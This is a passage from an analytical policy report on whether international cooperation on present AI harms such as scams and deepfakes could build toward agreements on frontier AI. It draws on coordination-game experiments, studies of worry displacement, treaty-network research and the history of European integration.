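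Before the jump, both sets of groups that started with low stakes had succeeded about 70% of the time. When the stake rose from 2 to 14, the share of players contributing fell by only about 15 percentage points, but the share of groups succeeding fell by about 40, because a group fails if even one member does not contribute. If each member independently contributes with probability 0.9, a group of four succeeds 66% of the time, but a group of eleven, the number of states in ASEAN, succeeds only 31% of the time.

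For a group of states, going from removing deepfakes to inspecting frontier developers is a jump. A more gradual path might go from sharing malware warnings to admitting breaches in government networks, then to reporting incidents that involve AI models, and then to testing models together before release. Nobody can put these steps on a single scale of points, so it is hard to say which is too big. In the Beijing experiment, the researchers raised the stakes every round and the players only had to respond, but governments have to agree to each increase. Schmitter expected most of them to stop at the first level that suited them.

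Early failures also lasted. After a group failed in one round, it succeeded in the next less than 20% of the time, and often never. About three in ten groups with an easy start failed even at 2 points. If a weak agreement on scams visibly fails, its members could therefore be less willing to try something harder. States have an advantage over the players because they can usually find out which government let them down and raise the matter with it.

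After the twelve rounds, the researchers shuffled everyone into new groups and kept the stake high. Of the players whose stakes had risen gradually, 86.1% contributed in the first round with their new partners, compared with 73.9% of the others. The difference was gone by the second round. The gradual players had expected their new partners to contribute, found that many did not, and stopped. Officials who move from a successful working group on scams to a new body on frontier AI may arrive with more goodwill than their colleagues, but it probably won't last long if their colleagues don't share it.

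The researchers' explanation is that players learn what to expect of each other. They tested this in 2013 with 24 people at Xiamen University, who predicted each round how many of their partners would contribute. Players mostly acted on their stated beliefs and revised them after seeing each round's result. The sample was tiny, and people may state beliefs that justify what they already decided to do.

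### Adding members and changing the game

Cooperation can also start small by having few members at first. In the game in Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and is paid based on that number and the lowest number anyone in the group picks. If everyone picks 7, each earns 90 cents. A player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 loses 30 cents, while picking 1 earns 30 cents for certain. Pairs usually settle on 7, but large groups almost always fall to 1, as did all five twelve-person groups that Weber started at full size.

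Weber then grew groups from two people to twelve, almost always adding one person at a time. In nine groups, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had. Five of these nine groups held a minimum of 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size, and three of the five held it at 7. In three other groups, the newcomers knew nothing about the earlier rounds, and the minimum had fallen to 1 in all three by the time they had eight members. The samples are small, and the difference between the informed groups and those that started large is only suggestive when each group counts as one observation.

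A regional CERT can apply this lesson easily. It should let each government that joins see how earlier members answered each other's alerts, and it should tell the earlier members that the new one has seen this. The pace of growth also matters. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let a participant decide how fast each group grew. All four of these participants expanded their groups too quickly, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again more slowly and succeeded.

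Weber kept the task equally demanding throughout, so the experiment does not particularly favour starting with present harms. It fits at least as well with a plan for two or three governments that host frontier developers to agree on rules for frontier models and admit others later. A large group that starts with deepfakes has low stakes but many members, and Weber's results suggest that having many members is itself an obstacle.

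*Behavioral Spillovers in Coordination Games* (Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta, 2011) comes closest to testing whether cooperation spills over from one issue to another, because its participants played two different games. One was a weakest-link game like Weber's. In the other, the payoff depended on the group's median choice, so one low contributor could not ruin the result. Groups that did well in the easier median game went on to do better in the weakest-link game, though the effect was weaker when players had new partners. Failure in the weakest-link game did not harm play in the median game, which is mildly reassuring for governments that fear a failed negotiation on frontier AI would harm their work on scams.

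The carry-over appeared when people played one game after the other but not when they played both at once, according to Cason, Samek and Sheremeta in another version of the paper. Governments are now trying to deal with present harms and frontier risk at the same time, which is the arrangement that produced no carry-over. The two games were also far more alike than a deepfake law and a test for dangerous capabilities. In both games, players picked a level of effort, and everyone gained if everyone picked a high one.

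### When a partner can gain by cheating

In a weakest-link game, no player gains by holding back while the others do their part, so players hold back only out of fear that someone else will. Cooperation is harder in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Starting small may help there as well. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how much of a fixed total was at stake in each game. Players earned most when the second game was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. The paper gives the example of wary countries that start with cultural exchanges and work up to military treaties.

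A small first step can also mislead. When little is at stake, a player who plans to cheat later risks little by cooperating to draw a partner into a bigger game. Andreoni and Samuelson model a population in which some people always cooperate, some never do, and the rest cooperate if they think their partner probably will. As more of the total stakes move into the second game, more people cooperate in the first, but mutual cooperation in the first is increasingly likely to be followed by one or both players defecting in the second. If the second game is an agreement on frontier AI, it holds nearly all of the stakes. Good behaviour on deepfakes would then be common, and governments would learn little from it, as in the trust example.

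Whether racing to build AI resembles a weakest-link game depends on what each side thinks it would gain by winning. In a hypothetical example, two states can each build a dangerous model or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, it gets *x* and the other gets 1. When *x* is 3, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so reassurance that the other will hold back can prevent a race. When *x* is 5, each prefers to build whatever the other does, so reassurance makes no difference.

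People who expect a model to escape its builder's control will put *x* below 4, because the builder would suffer along with everyone else, while those who expect it to give its owner a lasting military lead will put *x* above 4. If two governments disagree about *x*, one needs reassurance and the other needs inspections and penalties. Keeping models away from terrorists is probably closer to the weakest-link case, because both Washington and Beijing would lose from a leak. Slowing model development is probably closer to the prisoner's dilemma, at least as governments see it today. The Beijing results apply much better to agreements of the weakest-link kind.

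Students in a laboratory differ from states in other ways too. The Beijing participants earned about three dollars each for less than an hour of play. They could not leave their group, bargain, write anything down, or punish anyone. States can do all of these things, and talking and monitoring should make cooperation easier for them than it was for the students. But a government does not have a single set of payoffs, because its companies, armed forces and voters may want different things, and an election can change which of them it listens to. The experiments show that gradual steps can build confidence among people who share an interest in success but doubt each other, but not how large this effect would be among governments or whether it would survive a change of leaders.

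### Whether one AI worry displaces another

Lock-in could begin with public opinion. If people have a limited amount of concern about AI, stories about deepfakes might use it up and leave voters indifferent to frontier risk. The best experiment on competing AI worries tests the reverse claim, that attention to existential risk distracts people from present harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, about 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real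 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The stories about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not significant after correction for multiple hypothesis testing.

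One result did point towards distraction: in the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the same correction. The third experiment was larger and found a slight change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the results may reflect a difference between the countries, but chance seems a more likely explanation for the second experiment's result. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones.

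None of this tests lock-in, which requires stories about present harms to reduce concern about frontier risk. The effect may not be the same in both directions. Participants already thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, so a few headlines about existential risk might not reduce their concern about immediate harms, even if headlines about immediate harms would reduce their weaker concern about existential risk. Stories about present harms could also increase concern about frontier risk, for example if a story about deepfakes made AI in general seem more dangerous.

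No published experiment appears to have settled this. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, but their tests of distraction concern the group that read about existential risk. Their data are public, so another researcher could run the missing comparison fairly easily.

Rating scales also make displacement hard to find, because a participant can give every danger a 9. Trippenbach and colleagues avoided this in their message test by making people choose between messages, so a message about jobs could score well only if people chose it over others. But because the format forces this competition, the low score for existential risk does not show that caring about jobs makes people care less about extinction.

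In the test, messages about weapons of mass destruction formed a separate theme and did moderately well, especially among the oldest respondents and people who had voted for Donald Trump. The public may therefore respond to some kinds of frontier risk even if messages about extinction leave most people unmoved. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Concern about a present harm may thus produce little demand for any policy.

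### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists have studied a more general version of the question by testing the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which is that people who grow more worried about one threat become less worried about others. COVID-19 was a natural experiment because people everywhere had a huge new worry within weeks. Most of the studies looked at what happened to concern about climate change.

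Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, asked 1,858 British residents the same questions in April 2019 and again in June 2020. On three of four measures, respondents rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Although Britain was still under a fairly strict lockdown in June 2020, 55% named climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% named COVID-19.

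People remained as worried about climate change as before the pandemic, but they talked about it less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million Twitter posts from Britain and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064% in the months after.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. In an earlier conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), they drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, and reported that people who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change.

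In the tweets and news articles used for the poster, attention to terrorism and climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, while attention to unemployment and the economy increased. This is what one would expect if a new threat draws attention to concerns that seem connected to it and away from others. For AI, much would then depend on whether people see deepfakes and frontier models as parts of one problem. A cyber attack by an AI model might well draw attention to the model's other dangers, but a fake video of a politician probably draws attention to elections.

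Other researchers read similar evidence as support for the finite pool of worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* finds that Twitter users posted less about climate change between 2019 and 2021 when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, even though newspapers and broadcasters covered climate change more in 2021. But the number of posts measures attention rather than worry, so this result is consistent with what Evensen and Sisco found. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the overall evidence mixed and notes that worry about the climate has fallen during armed conflicts.

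Newer concerns may also be easier to displace. Lorraine Whitmarsh, one of Evensen's co-authors, found in earlier work that the 2008 recession did displace concern about climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Frontier AI risk has had far less time to become one, so public concern about it may more closely resemble concern about climate change in 2008.

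Surveys of what people fear will tend to understate lock-in if attention is more limited than worry. A parliament can hold only so many debates in a week, and a minister can read only so many briefings. Research on attention after real disasters is more direct evidence on this than any survey.

Even a good measure of public attention would not show how governments divide their staff and money between AI risks. People can worry about both scams and loss of control, but a small ministry cannot send its few AI specialists to two negotiations at once. A more useful study would count the staff and money that governments gave to frontier risk before and after they joined an agreement on a present harm, and compare them with similar governments that did not join. A cheaper study could ask officials to divide a fixed budget between AI risks after only some of them had read a briefing on deepfakes.

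## What treaty records show about cooperation crossing subjects

Treaty records cover real governments over decades, which no laboratory experiment can do. Researchers looking for spillover usually record which agreements each pair of countries has in each year, then test whether having one kind makes a pair more likely to sign another. Causation is hard to establish because friendly governments sign many treaties of every kind, so two kinds can occur together even if neither leads to the other.

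In an invented example, 100 pairs of countries are friendly and 100 are not. Each friendly pair has a 60% chance of signing a treaty on scams and a separate 60% chance of signing one on testing AI models. For each unfriendly pair, both chances are 10%. Neither treaty affects the other. Yet 53% of the pairs with a scam treaty would also have a testing treaty, compared with 25% of the pairs without one. Someone who saw only the treaties would conclude that cooperation on scams doubled the chance of cooperation on testing.

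Comparing friendly pairs of countries only with other friendly pairs would remove the illusion, but no database records friendship. Researchers use substitutes such as trade, alliances, distance and voting at the United Nations, and the choice of substitute can decide the result. Three early studies found that countries sharing a river had more low-level conflict. *Shared Rivers and Conflict* (Brochmann and Gleditsch, 2012) used fuller data and a better control for geography, and argued that the link was spurious.

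The order in which two governments sign treaties is only limited evidence that the earlier ones led to the later ones. Governments that have already decided to improve relations may start with the easiest agreement, which then looks like the cause of the harder ones, even though the later cooperation might have happened anyway. This problem applies to treaty statistics as well as to single cases.

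### Friends of friends

Treaties can also affect countries that did not sign them. A new fisheries agreement between Japan and South Korea took effect in January 1999, and one between Japan and China followed in June 2000. China had asked for access to Japanese waters for 4,000 vessels, and Japan allowed 600. Chinese boats moved into Korean waters instead, Korean officials pressed for faster talks, and China and South Korea had their own agreement by June 2001. A method that treats each pair of countries as a separate case would miss how Japan's limit on Chinese vessels led to that agreement.

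Kinne (2013), in *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, uses that story to introduce a study of 1,709 agreements between pairs of states on commodities, military matters, science and fisheries, dating from the Second World War to 1980. Kinne simulated how the network of agreements grew, starting from the real agreements of one year and letting governments add new ones one at a time. Each simulated government scores every possible partner on a weighted sum of features, such as distance, trade and the number of partners the two already share. It then proposes an agreement to a partner with a high score, which accepts if it gains too. The computer adjusts the weights until the simulated networks resemble the real ones.

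The weight on shared partners was 0.549, so each additional partner that two countries had in common multiplied the chance of an agreement between them by *e*^0.549, or 1.73, an increase of 73%. Five more shared partners made an agreement about fifteen times as likely. Each additional agreement that a country had with anyone made it about 5% more likely to be chosen as a partner. Together, these two features predicted new agreements better than any set of the usual explanations, such as trade, wealth and military power.

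One reason may be that a government can learn about a state it distrusts from a partner they share. In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on cultural exchanges, partly because each suspected the other's motives. Over the next two years the Soviet Union signed exchange agreements with Belgium, Norway, France and Britain. The United States could then see what terms the Soviets would accept and that its own allies considered them trustworthy enough. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Union in 1958.

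None of this shows that cooperation on one subject leads to cooperation on another. The 73% figure combines all four subjects. When Kinne analysed them separately, a shared partner raised the chance of an agreement by 75% for commodities, 76% for military matters, 121% for science and almost 300% for fisheries. Since the effect is at least as strong within each subject, it could occur without cooperation on one subject influencing another. The study is better evidence that cooperation spreads from country to country. Two governments that each test AI models jointly with Britain might find it easier to test models with each other, even if none of the three had worked together on deepfakes.

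### Investment treaties and defence agreements

*Bilateral treaty networks* (Kinne and Peinhardt, 2024) comes closer to the question because it examines whether one kind of treaty leads to a different kind. A bilateral investment treaty protects companies from one country that invest in the other, and lets them take disputes with the host government to international arbitration. A defence cooperation agreement covers routine military work such as joint exercises, research, arms sales and peacekeeping. It doesn't commit either side to fight for the other, and it has no formal link to economic matters.

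The study covers 1990 to 2010. It extends the simulation so that each government has two scores, one for choosing investment partners and one for choosing defence partners, and agreements of either kind can affect both scores. This lets the two networks influence each other as they grow. The model also controls for distance, trade, voting at the United Nations and other signs of friendliness.

An investment treaty between two countries raised the probability of a defence agreement between them by about 95%, but a defence agreement lowered the probability of an investment treaty by about 21%. These are relative changes, so if a pair had a 2% chance of signing a defence agreement, an investment treaty would raise it to about 4%.

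The 95% figure is the best statistical evidence for the stepping-stone view. In Hoffmann's terms, cooperation in low politics made cooperation in high politics more likely. But joint exercises and officer training are among the easier forms of defence cooperation, so the finding gives little support to the hope that work on scams could lead to inspections of frontier developers.

This result also conflicts with older research, which mostly found that allies trade more with each other but that trade does not make alliances more likely. Kinne and Peinhardt think treaties give a cleaner test because governments sign them, whereas private companies do most trade. Even so, the result reverses when researchers measure economic and military ties differently, so it is hard to apply to AI with much confidence.

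They argue that the result is lopsided because governments build the two sets of treaties for different purposes. A country whose companies invest abroad wants partners that will accept its terms, and it gains nothing if those partners also have treaties with one another. Kinne and Peinhardt call this a strategy of hierarchy. In defence, governments prefer a community, a group whose members all work with each other, because that makes it easier to share secrets and plan exercises. A government with many defence partners is harder to pressure. It may also change its rules on ports, banking or internet access to suit those partners, which can hurt foreign investors.

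| What already exists in the other network | Effect on the chance of an investment treaty | Effect on the chance of a defence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement between the same two countries | About 21% lower | About 95% higher |
| Many agreements held by the possible partner | Lower | None found |
| Similar sets of partners | None found | Higher |

The number of partners mattered more than the direct link. Governments were roughly 75% less likely to choose a country with 38 defence agreements (about as many as Argentina had) for an investment treaty than a country with eight (about as many as Ecuador had).

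The theory's predictions were fairly accurate. Kinne and Peinhardt correctly predicted that having many defence partners would make a country less attractive as an investment partner, and that countries with similar investment partners would be more likely to form defence ties with each other. They wrongly expected similar defence partners to make an investment treaty less likely. They also tested the standard view that each kind of treaty encourages the other between the same two countries, and found support for only half of it. They explained the 21% drop only after seeing it, so that explanation deserves less weight than their successful predictions.

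For AI, the direction of spillover and the fit between the two subjects both matter. Cyber defenders resemble defence partners because a warning is more useful when everyone in the group passes it on. Agreements on frontier models could follow the same pattern if governments want a circle of trusted states that share test results. They could also come to resemble investment treaties. Very few countries host frontier developers and many others want access to the models, so a host government may prefer to offer access to one country at a time on its own terms. It would then have reason to avoid a close-knit group of cyber partners that could bargain together, so cooperation on present harms could make an agreement with that host less likely.

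That mechanism would differ from lock-in, since nobody would have run out of budget or attention. It would also weaken the hope that issue linkage gets easier as states work together on more issues.

### Shared rivers and wider relations

Work on scams is more like managing a shared river than protecting foreign investors, because both scams and shared rivers pose everyday cross-border problems that governments often regard as technical. Political scientists have tested whether cooperation over water improves relations between countries more generally.

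Ide and Detges (2018), in *International water cooperation and environmental peacemaking*, counted friendly dealings over water between pairs of states from 1956 to 2006 and compared the counts with a scale of relations that distinguishes the absence of fighting from closer forms of peace. The more such dealings a pair had in the previous ten years, the more likely its relations were to improve, though this held mainly for pairs not in acute conflict.

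Detges and Ide (2019) acknowledge a selection problem in *International Water Cooperation Opens the Door to Peacemaking*. Cooperation over water may improve relations or may only be a sign that governments want better relations, and the researchers suspect "a bit of both". When peace talks between Israel and Jordan stalled in the early 1990s, negotiators often turned to water because it was less sensitive. This helped to keep the talks going, but both governments were already negotiating.

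*Does environmental peacemaking between states work?* (Ide 2018) examined a harder group, pairs of states with long and often violent rivalries. Ide's later summary, *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics*, describes the evidence as 3,164 observations, each of one pair in one year between 1946 and 2010, a structured comparison of 20 cases, and six case studies. An agreement on water or conservation made reconciliation more likely in the next five years, but only where reconciliation had already begun, and it was seldom the main cause. Political stability in both countries and earlier environmental cooperation between them also helped.

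If AI works the same way, cooperation on scams could help governments whose relations are already improving, but it would do little for rivals that have not started to reconcile. These studies also measure whether relations improve in general, and two countries can have excellent relations while neither has anyone able to test an AI model.

Other research on rivers finds that treaties clearly help cooperation on water but have less benefit beyond it. Brochmann (2012), in *Signing River Treaties*, covered every international river basin from 1948 to 1999 and found that a water treaty led to more cooperation on water. *Do treaties matter?* also links more treaties to more cooperation, but finds no support for the claim that they reduce conflict. However, Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, found that among countries that signed river treaties between 1950 and 2000, treaties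 with stronger institutions offset the added risk of military conflict from water shortages.

According to Karreth and Tir (2018), in *International agreement design and the moderating role of domestic bureaucratic quality*, treaties with strong institutions on paper work far less well when the members' civil services are weak or controlled by their governments. Earlier researchers could overlook this because most of the treaties were between rich countries. A regional CERT would probably face the same problem if some of its members had few officials able to act on an alert.

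The largest recent study in this field, *Peace treaties' environmental provisions and conflict recurrence* (Böhmelt and Bakaki, 2026), analysed 1,258 peace agreements from 1990 to 2020, most of them unrelated to rivers. The agreements covered civil wars as well as wars between states. In one model, the risk of renewed fighting was 6.7% without an environmental clause and 2.7% with one. Negotiators do not add these clauses at random, so the study also estimated the choice to include a clause and the risk of renewed fighting together. This method put the reduction in risk at 10 to 13 percentage points.

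A 10-point reduction looks too large. Across all the agreements, it would mean that at least 126 would have failed if none had contained an environmental clause. Only 85 did fail, so the clauses would have to have prevented failure in at least 41 of the 115 agreements that had them, or over a third. Long agreements are more likely to mention the environment, and Böhmelt and Bakaki note that thorough agreements last longer, but their main models do not adjust the risk of renewed fighting for an agreement's length. An environmental clause may partly be a sign that the negotiators had dealt with everything else.

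### Signatures and performance

Most of these studies count signed agreements, which may change nothing. Ide and Detges therefore counted actual dealings over water. In the interview *Five Questions on Defense Cooperation Agreements*, Kinne (2025) distinguishes complying with a treaty from achieving something with it. A country that promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by a quarter has not complied, but the treaty may still have worked.

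Kinne's later research measures what governments do together, such as peacekeeping and arms sales. Countries that share more defence partners cooperate more in these ways, apparently because working with the same third country has already aligned their policies. For example, there are only two systems for refuelling aircraft in flight, and air forces that have both adopted the American one can refuel each other's planes. A common format for incident reports could help AI agencies in a similar way if it also suited incidents involving frontier models, but a format designed for phishing might need replacing.

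The treaty studies also deal mainly with pairs of countries. Kinne and Peinhardt left out multilateral agreements because joining an existing treaty is a different decision from negotiating one with a single partner. In the 2010s, governments signed more than 30 bilateral agreements for every multilateral one. But a regional CERT is multilateral, and these results don't show how a group that must reach consensus would take on a new subject.

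None of the data concern AI, and governments have signed too few agreements on frontier models for anyone to run the same tests on them. The timescales also differ, because Ide and Detges looked back over ten years of dealings between each pair of states, while the models covered by an agreement signed today would be obsolete long before a decade had passed.

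## European integration since 1951

Haas, Hoffmann and their successors built their theories on Western Europe, so its history is not an independent test of them. It is still the best-documented case of governments extending cooperation from one subject to the next, and it includes failures. Within seven years, the same six governments shared control of coal and steel, failed to create a common army, and founded two more communities, one of which flourished while the other stalled.

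### Coal, soldiers, atoms and trade

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the coal and steel treaty in April 1951. It created a High Authority whose decisions bound both companies and governments. France had already proposed a much bolder step in October 1950, when the Korean War had made German rearmament more urgent. Its prime minister, René Pleven, suggested a European army that would include Germans, as the historian Mourlon-Druol recounts. The six countries signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in 1952.

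The French parliament then rejected the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty. Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister, had tried to make the treaty less supranational but failed to persuade France's partners, and he did not make the vote a question of confidence in his government. On 30 August 1954 the deputies voted 319 to 264 to postpone the debate, which ended the project. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* says that every partner except Italy had already ratified, and Italy was ready to. Papers Past's *FINAL VOTE*, a press report from that night, quotes the veteran politician Édouard Herriot telling the deputies that the Community "would mean the end of France".

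The vote fits Hoffmann's division between low and high politics, but it is a weaker test of that division than it appears. Pleven proposed the army before the coal and steel treaty existed, so the proposal did not grow out of cooperation on coal. The vote also came only two years after the High Authority started work, which left little time for habits of cooperation to form.

The failure did no lasting damage to cooperation on coal and steel. It also did little to weaken the six countries' security, because the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) was there to defend them. Papers Past's *N.A.T.O. Grows In Importance* reports that a NATO spokesman said that night that the result made the alliance "more important than ever". West Germany joined NATO the next year.

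In March 1957 the six signed two more treaties in Rome, one setting up the common market and the other Euratom, a community for nuclear energy. Jean Monnet, who had devised the coal and steel plan, expected more of Euratom than of the common market. Nuclear power was new and expensive, and few companies yet had interests in it to protect. But integration advanced mainly through the common market. Its members abolished the tariffs between them by July 1968, eighteen months early, while France and others kept their nuclear programmes national. Euratom was left mainly with joint research and the inspection of civil nuclear material. Its treaty exempts material meant for defence.

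Frontier AI has more in common with reactors than with tariffs, since it is new, costly and of military interest. If governments treated it as they treated nuclear technology under Euratom, they would keep control of it themselves but might still admit inspectors to its civilian side. They have not yet agreed to such inspections for AI models.

European states kept defence under national control for decades. The EU acquired its own defence policy only at the end of the 1990s, and its members still make nearly all decisions on it unanimously.

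### Open borders

The clearest functional link in the European record begins with border checks. In June 1985 France, West Germany and the three Benelux countries agreed at Schengen, in Luxembourg, to abolish checks at their common borders. They started with private cars, which police would watch drive slowly past instead of stopping. Abolishing the checks altogether was harder, because a traveller could then enter through any member and go on to the rest, so each country depended on how well the others guarded their outer borders.

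The 1990 convention that put the Schengen Agreement into effect has chapters on external borders, visas, police cooperation and which state must handle an asylum claim. The Centre for European Reform (2019) calls these "compensatory measures" and notes that members pay for border guards, computer systems and asylum processing. Schengen began outside EU law and became part of it through the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *The Schengen area in crisis* reports that the five officials who signed the agreement in 1985 later admitted that "no one understood the stakes".

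This was the kind of spillover Haas described, even if officials exaggerated how much the old checks had achieved, as Niemann and Schmitter argued. Governments gave up a national safeguard and needed each other's help to replace it. Cooperation on deepfakes or scams rarely works this way, because a government that joins keeps all the defences it had before. A closer parallel would be an agreement to accept each other's tests of AI models. If one country stopped testing models that another had already approved, it would have a strong reason to care how the other ran its tests.

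The common border and asylum rules proved weak under pressure. In 2015 the number of people seeking asylum in the EU doubled to nearly 1.3 million. The rules normally made the country of arrival responsible for asylum claims, which overwhelmed Greece in particular. Germany brought back some border checks in September, and Austria, Denmark, France, Norway and Sweden did the same. By 2021 these "temporary" controls had become almost permanent in several countries, according to *A Europe Without Internal Frontiers* (Salomon and Rijpma, 2021). Governments reformed the border and asylum rules in 2024, but SIEPS (2024), a Swedish institute for European policy, judges that the changes are not enough to restore a lasting zone without internal borders.

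Opening the borders brought asylum and policing under common rules, but it didn't make governments willing to share the burden when many people arrived at once.

### From SARS to COVID-19

Open borders also gave the EU a reason to cooperate on disease. In 2003, the Commission proposed a European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, arguing that because people now crossed internal borders without checks, an outbreak that one country failed to contain could quickly threaten others.

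Planning for the EU's disease-control centre, which opened in 2005, began before severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread from China in 2003. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)441* (2003) describes a network of national disease institutes that the Commission had managed since 1999. Outside reviewers found weaknesses in the network in 2000 and 2001, and the member states' own epidemiologists favoured an EU centre in 2002. Carstens (2003) reported in April that officials were already "well advanced" in drafting the law when SARS gave it extra priority. The EU had only 31 probable cases by July, according to Research Professional News' *Europe’s disease-control agency boss Andrea Ammon on learning lessons from the pandemic*. Accounts of the centre still usually begin with SARS. *The European Health Union*, for example, attributes the centre to the EU's uncoordinated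 response to the disease.

Governments kept the new disease control centre weak. European Voice's *Byrne outlines his plans for disease control centre* (2003) reports that they had just blocked the Commission's attempt to gain new powers over epidemics in the draft EU constitution. The centre was to start with about 40 staff and €3.7 million, and it could not order quarantines or travel bans. The outbreak, which was frightening but mild, thus sped up the centre's creation but did not persuade governments to give it authority.

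COVID-19 was a far larger test. The EU, Britain and their closest neighbours had reported 177,000 deaths by the end of June 2020. The centre activated its emergency plan on 9 January, two weeks before Europe's first confirmed case, and met national contact points every week from February. However, the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's initial contribution to the public health response to COVID-19* (2021) describes how the centre could only give advice and relied on national figures that were often late, incomplete or hard to compare.

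The centre also made mistakes that more power would not have prevented. The auditors returned to the subject in 2024 and found that the centre had at first thought the virus unlikely to reach the EU (IEU Monitoring, 2024). It called for "immediate targeted action" only on 12 March, three days after Italy announced a national lockdown, and issued guidance on masks and contact tracing near the end of the first wave. If the centre had been able to give orders in January, they would probably have been too lax.

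The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for sale across the EU, did better than the disease centre. It contacted potential vaccine developers early and shortened its procedures, and the Commission approved each vaccine within days of the agency's recommendation (Euronews, 2024). The agency had advantages the centre lacked. Its 2020 budget was €358 million, against the centre's €61 million, companies needed its assessment to use the EU's central approval route, and it already assessed ordinary medicines every year. Its work is the closest European parallel to testing AI models before release, and its record suggests that a body with routine legal duties adapts to an emergency better than one that mainly gives advice.

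Governments then strengthened the system. Under rules adopted in 2022, the centre runs a task force that can go to outbreaks, coordinates a network of laboratories and monitors national emergency plans. Its budget reached €90 million in 2023. But Kokki and Ammon (2023), both on the centre's staff, confirm in *Preparing Europe for future health threats and crises* that its recommendations are still not binding. The Commission had wanted the centre to audit national plans, but governments sought to replace "audit" with "examine" in the negotiations, according to Eerens, Hrzic and Clemens (2022) in *The architecture of the European Union’s pandemic preparedness and response policy framework*.

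The Commission also created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in 2021 to oversee the development, production and distribution of vaccines and other supplies in an emergency. The auditors warned that some of HERA's work overlapped with the centre's. In Schmitter's terms this was partly spill-around, a new body beside the old one, though HERA has more practical power than the term implies. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, finds that HERA's work with countries outside the EU lacks funds, and that the EU's growing concern with industrial competitiveness could crowd out global health.

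Of the European cases, this one best supports the view that work on present harms prepares governments for catastrophe. A network for everyday outbreaks became an agency, which governments used in a disaster and then strengthened. But both the network and the agency dealt with infectious disease, much as a CERT that moves from ransomware to attacks by AI models would still be defending networks. Getting from the first network to the 2022 rules also took 23 years.

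### Failing forward

Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016) gave the name "failing forward" to this pattern of weak institutions that governments repair after a crisis. Governments that want different things agree on the least that all of them will accept, which leaves a gap in the new institution. The gap causes a crisis or makes one worse. Governments must then either retreat or give the institution more authority. They choose more authority, but again agree only on the minimum, which leaves another gap that can lead to the next crisis.

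Their example is the euro, whose founders created a common central bank but left bank supervision and budgets to national governments. When the financial crisis spread from the United States after 2007, some governments could not rescue their banks without risking bankruptcy themselves. Euro members set up emergency loans, then a permanent rescue fund, then common supervision of large banks. They still have no common deposit insurance. The argument draws on both main theories. Governments bargained in each round, as Moravcsik would expect, and earlier decisions created pressure between rounds, as Haas would.

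Reforms do not follow every crisis. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021), in *Failing forward*, list the conditions that make them more likely:

- The crisis affects many members, is unfamiliar, and seems to threaten the survival of the arrangement.
- European bodies already have some authority over the subject, but not all of it.
- Going back to national solutions would be very costly.

Defence does badly on the second condition because EU bodies have too little authority there to exploit a crisis. The EU also failed to respond effectively to attacks on the rule of law in Hungary and Poland. Opponents of action there found persuasive reasons for doing nothing, and two contributors to the same collection describe the EU as having "failed to fail forward".

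A regional CERT would meet the first condition after a serious attack by an AI model. It would probably not meet the others, since it has no authority over AI developers and a member could leave without losing much. People who favour starting with present harms could improve its chances by giving it one modest legal power from the start, such as a right to receive incident reports from companies.

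Failing forward requires the parties to survive the failure. Jones and colleagues call the economic results of the euro's piecemeal construction "catastrophic for the citizens" of many countries, but those countries survived and could take part in the reforms. After the worst frontier AI disasters, reform might not be possible. The pattern is more plausible for smaller AI disasters, though new models could arrive long before countries agree on another treaty.

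### Moravcsik's reading

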